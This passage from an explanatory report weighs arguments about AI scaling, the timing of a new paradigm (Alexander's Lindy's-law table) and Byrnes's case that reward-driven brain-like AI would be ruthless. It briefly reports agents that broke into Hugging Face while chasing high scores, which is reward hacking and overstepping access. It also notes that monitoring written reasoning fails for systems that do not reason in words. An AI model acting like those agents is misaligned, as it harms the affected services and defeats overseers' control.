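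Genewein and colleagues base their case for scaling on effective compute, which combines annual growth of 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10, so effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade. Anyone able to run one human-level system today could then run more copies than there are people, or fewer copies at much higher speed. The group finds it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if each copy were no cleverer than a person. For them, the central uncertainty is whether the inputs can keep growing for long enough.

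Spending is the input whose growth is most likely to slow, as the estimates of Anthropic's costs suggest. Without growth in spending, the other two factors give 4.5-fold growth a year, or about three million-fold over the decade. That would still allow a huge number of artificial workers, if AGI exists and can be copied. But a million copies of one system may share the same blind spots, and the report leaves open whether they would gain much from working together.

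More computation also helps less with some problems than with others. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain even with more compute. This includes chess, where programs improved by learning which moves to ignore. They also say that more compute is notoriously ineffective against some classes of problem, which people tackle with good approximations instead. Their case for scaling therefore still leaves a large role for better methods.

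### If a new paradigm is needed, how soon could it come?

People who think language models will fall short often conclude that superhuman AI, and any danger from it, must be far away. That conclusion also assumes that the missing idea will take a long time to find. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes this assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten.

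Alexander asks how big the required change is. LeCun's alternative would still use deep learning, so it might be a change about as large as the invention of the transformer in 2017. If deep learning itself has to go, the change is about as large as its rise around 2010. To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for *T* years will probably last about as long again. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the life of the current paradigm. The probability that a new one arrives within *t* years is then:

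$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. The table also applies the formula to other periods and to the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the oldest design on Alexander's list with several layers of artificial neurons.

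| The change needed is as big as | Age in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 25% | 36% | 53% | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 16% | 24% | 38% | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 years | 5% | 8% | 14% | 177 years |

Alexander's figures of three and five years are correct if one accepts the rule. The same rule gives a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer won't arrive until after 2053, which he doesn't mention.

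The rule depends mostly on the assumption that the present is a random moment, and history offers only a few cases to test it. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was also nine years old, so the rule would have given an even chance of the next great advance by 1985. On Alexander's list, it came in 2010. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that the rule is little help in predicting a particular case. Alexander thinks the rule overestimates the wait today, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will soon add to them. Later ideas may be harder to find, but he replies that in most fields the growing number of researchers roughly cancels that effect.

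The formula also estimates when the next big paradigm will arrive, not when AGI will. The transformer was a great advance after deep learning, but the people Alexander is answering think it fell short of AGI. If, for illustration, the next paradigm has an even chance of being the one that leads to AGI, his 25% becomes about 12%.

He has another reason for expecting little delay. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time building up computing power that today's companies already have. A new method could therefore go from discovery to full scale quickly. This is plausible if the method runs on the same chips, but Genewein and colleagues mention possible shifts to brain-like or analogue hardware, for which existing data centres would be much less useful. A method that learns from real experience could also be slow, because a robot must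 practise in real time unless a simulation is an adequate substitute.

Alexander also expects companies to stay with language models while they keep improving. If progress stalls, he predicts a few months of confusion while laboratories try ideas they already have, before scaling resumes. But a laboratory would first have to recognise the right idea among many, and he gives no evidence that a good enough one already exists. Still, his basic objection does not depend on his numbers being right. Rejecting language models as a route to AGI does not show how long an alternative will take, and even a 10% chance that one succeeds within several years is too high to treat the danger as remote.

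### Byrnes on a sudden and less human kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, thinks a new paradigm would make AI more dangerous. In his two-part essay *Foom & Doom* (2025), he agrees with LeCun that language models won't become superintelligent. He thinks the human brain uses a fairly simple general method of learning, because it handles farming, chess and quantum physics, and evolution can't have prepared it for all of them. He expects that someone will eventually work out the method and run it on a computer.

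Byrnes argues that before that, the research will look like an academic curiosity, much less impressive than the chatbots of the day. Once the method starts to work, he thinks, most of the difficulty will be over. He guesses that going from the first system that looks like early AGI to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which a small team could do in months. He also expects this kind of AI to need far less compute than today's largest models. If so, governments could not rely on the size of data centres to identify dangerous projects, and people would have little time to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

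Byrnes's worry about safety is about where a system gets its goals. A language model picks up habits from human writing, including being considerate, because it is trained to imitate people. The brain-like system he expects would learn mostly by finding out what earns rewards. He argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such a system care about people, and that by default it would be ruthless and act kindly only when that served its goals.

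Byrnes's claim about speed is the weaker part of his case. Past advances in AI took years of engineering after the first demonstration, and several worked well only at large scale. He can answer that a child's brain needs no team of engineers to improve it, but that brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. His claim about goals has more support, because present systems already illustrate it. Developers have put far more compute into language models' reinforcement learning since late 2024, and Christiano traced the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face to rewards for high scores. However, this shift also weakens the contrast Byrnes relies on, since language models may be losing some of the safety that came from imitation.

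Some sceptics of scaling hope to build systems much like those Byrnes fears. Sutton wants machines that have goals of their own and learn from experience. LeCun also wants systems that pursue objectives with the help of a world model, but he thinks they would be easier to control than language models, because designers would write their objectives and add explicit constraints, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from training. LeCun and Byrnes disagree about whether anyone can write such objectives without leaving out something important.

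LeCun also thinks there will be time to make superhuman AI safe. In 2024 he compared urgent work on controlling it to an attempt in 1925 to make jet airliners safe. Engineers could not have done it then, because they had no design to work on, and they made jets safe by improving them over decades. On this view, if superhuman AI needs a paradigm that is still unknown, society has years to prepare and can choose between designs, some of which may be easier to understand than today's networks. Sutskever, who fears the power of future AI more than LeCun does, has moved towards releasing systems gradually, so that people can see what they can do. He told Patel that even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become.

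This hope depends on the new systems improving slowly enough for people to survive and study their mistakes, as they could with aircraft. It also depends on who chooses which method to use. If several companies with large data centres are competing, the first to find a method that works may scale it up before anyone has compared it with a safer one.

Some of the preparation would remain more useful than the rest if a new paradigm replaced language models. Developers now check the reasoning that language models write out for signs of bad intentions, but this wouldn't work on a system like JEPA, which doesn't reason in words. Outside audits and rules for reporting incidents would carry over more easily, as long as governments don't limit them to language models or to training runs above a certain size.
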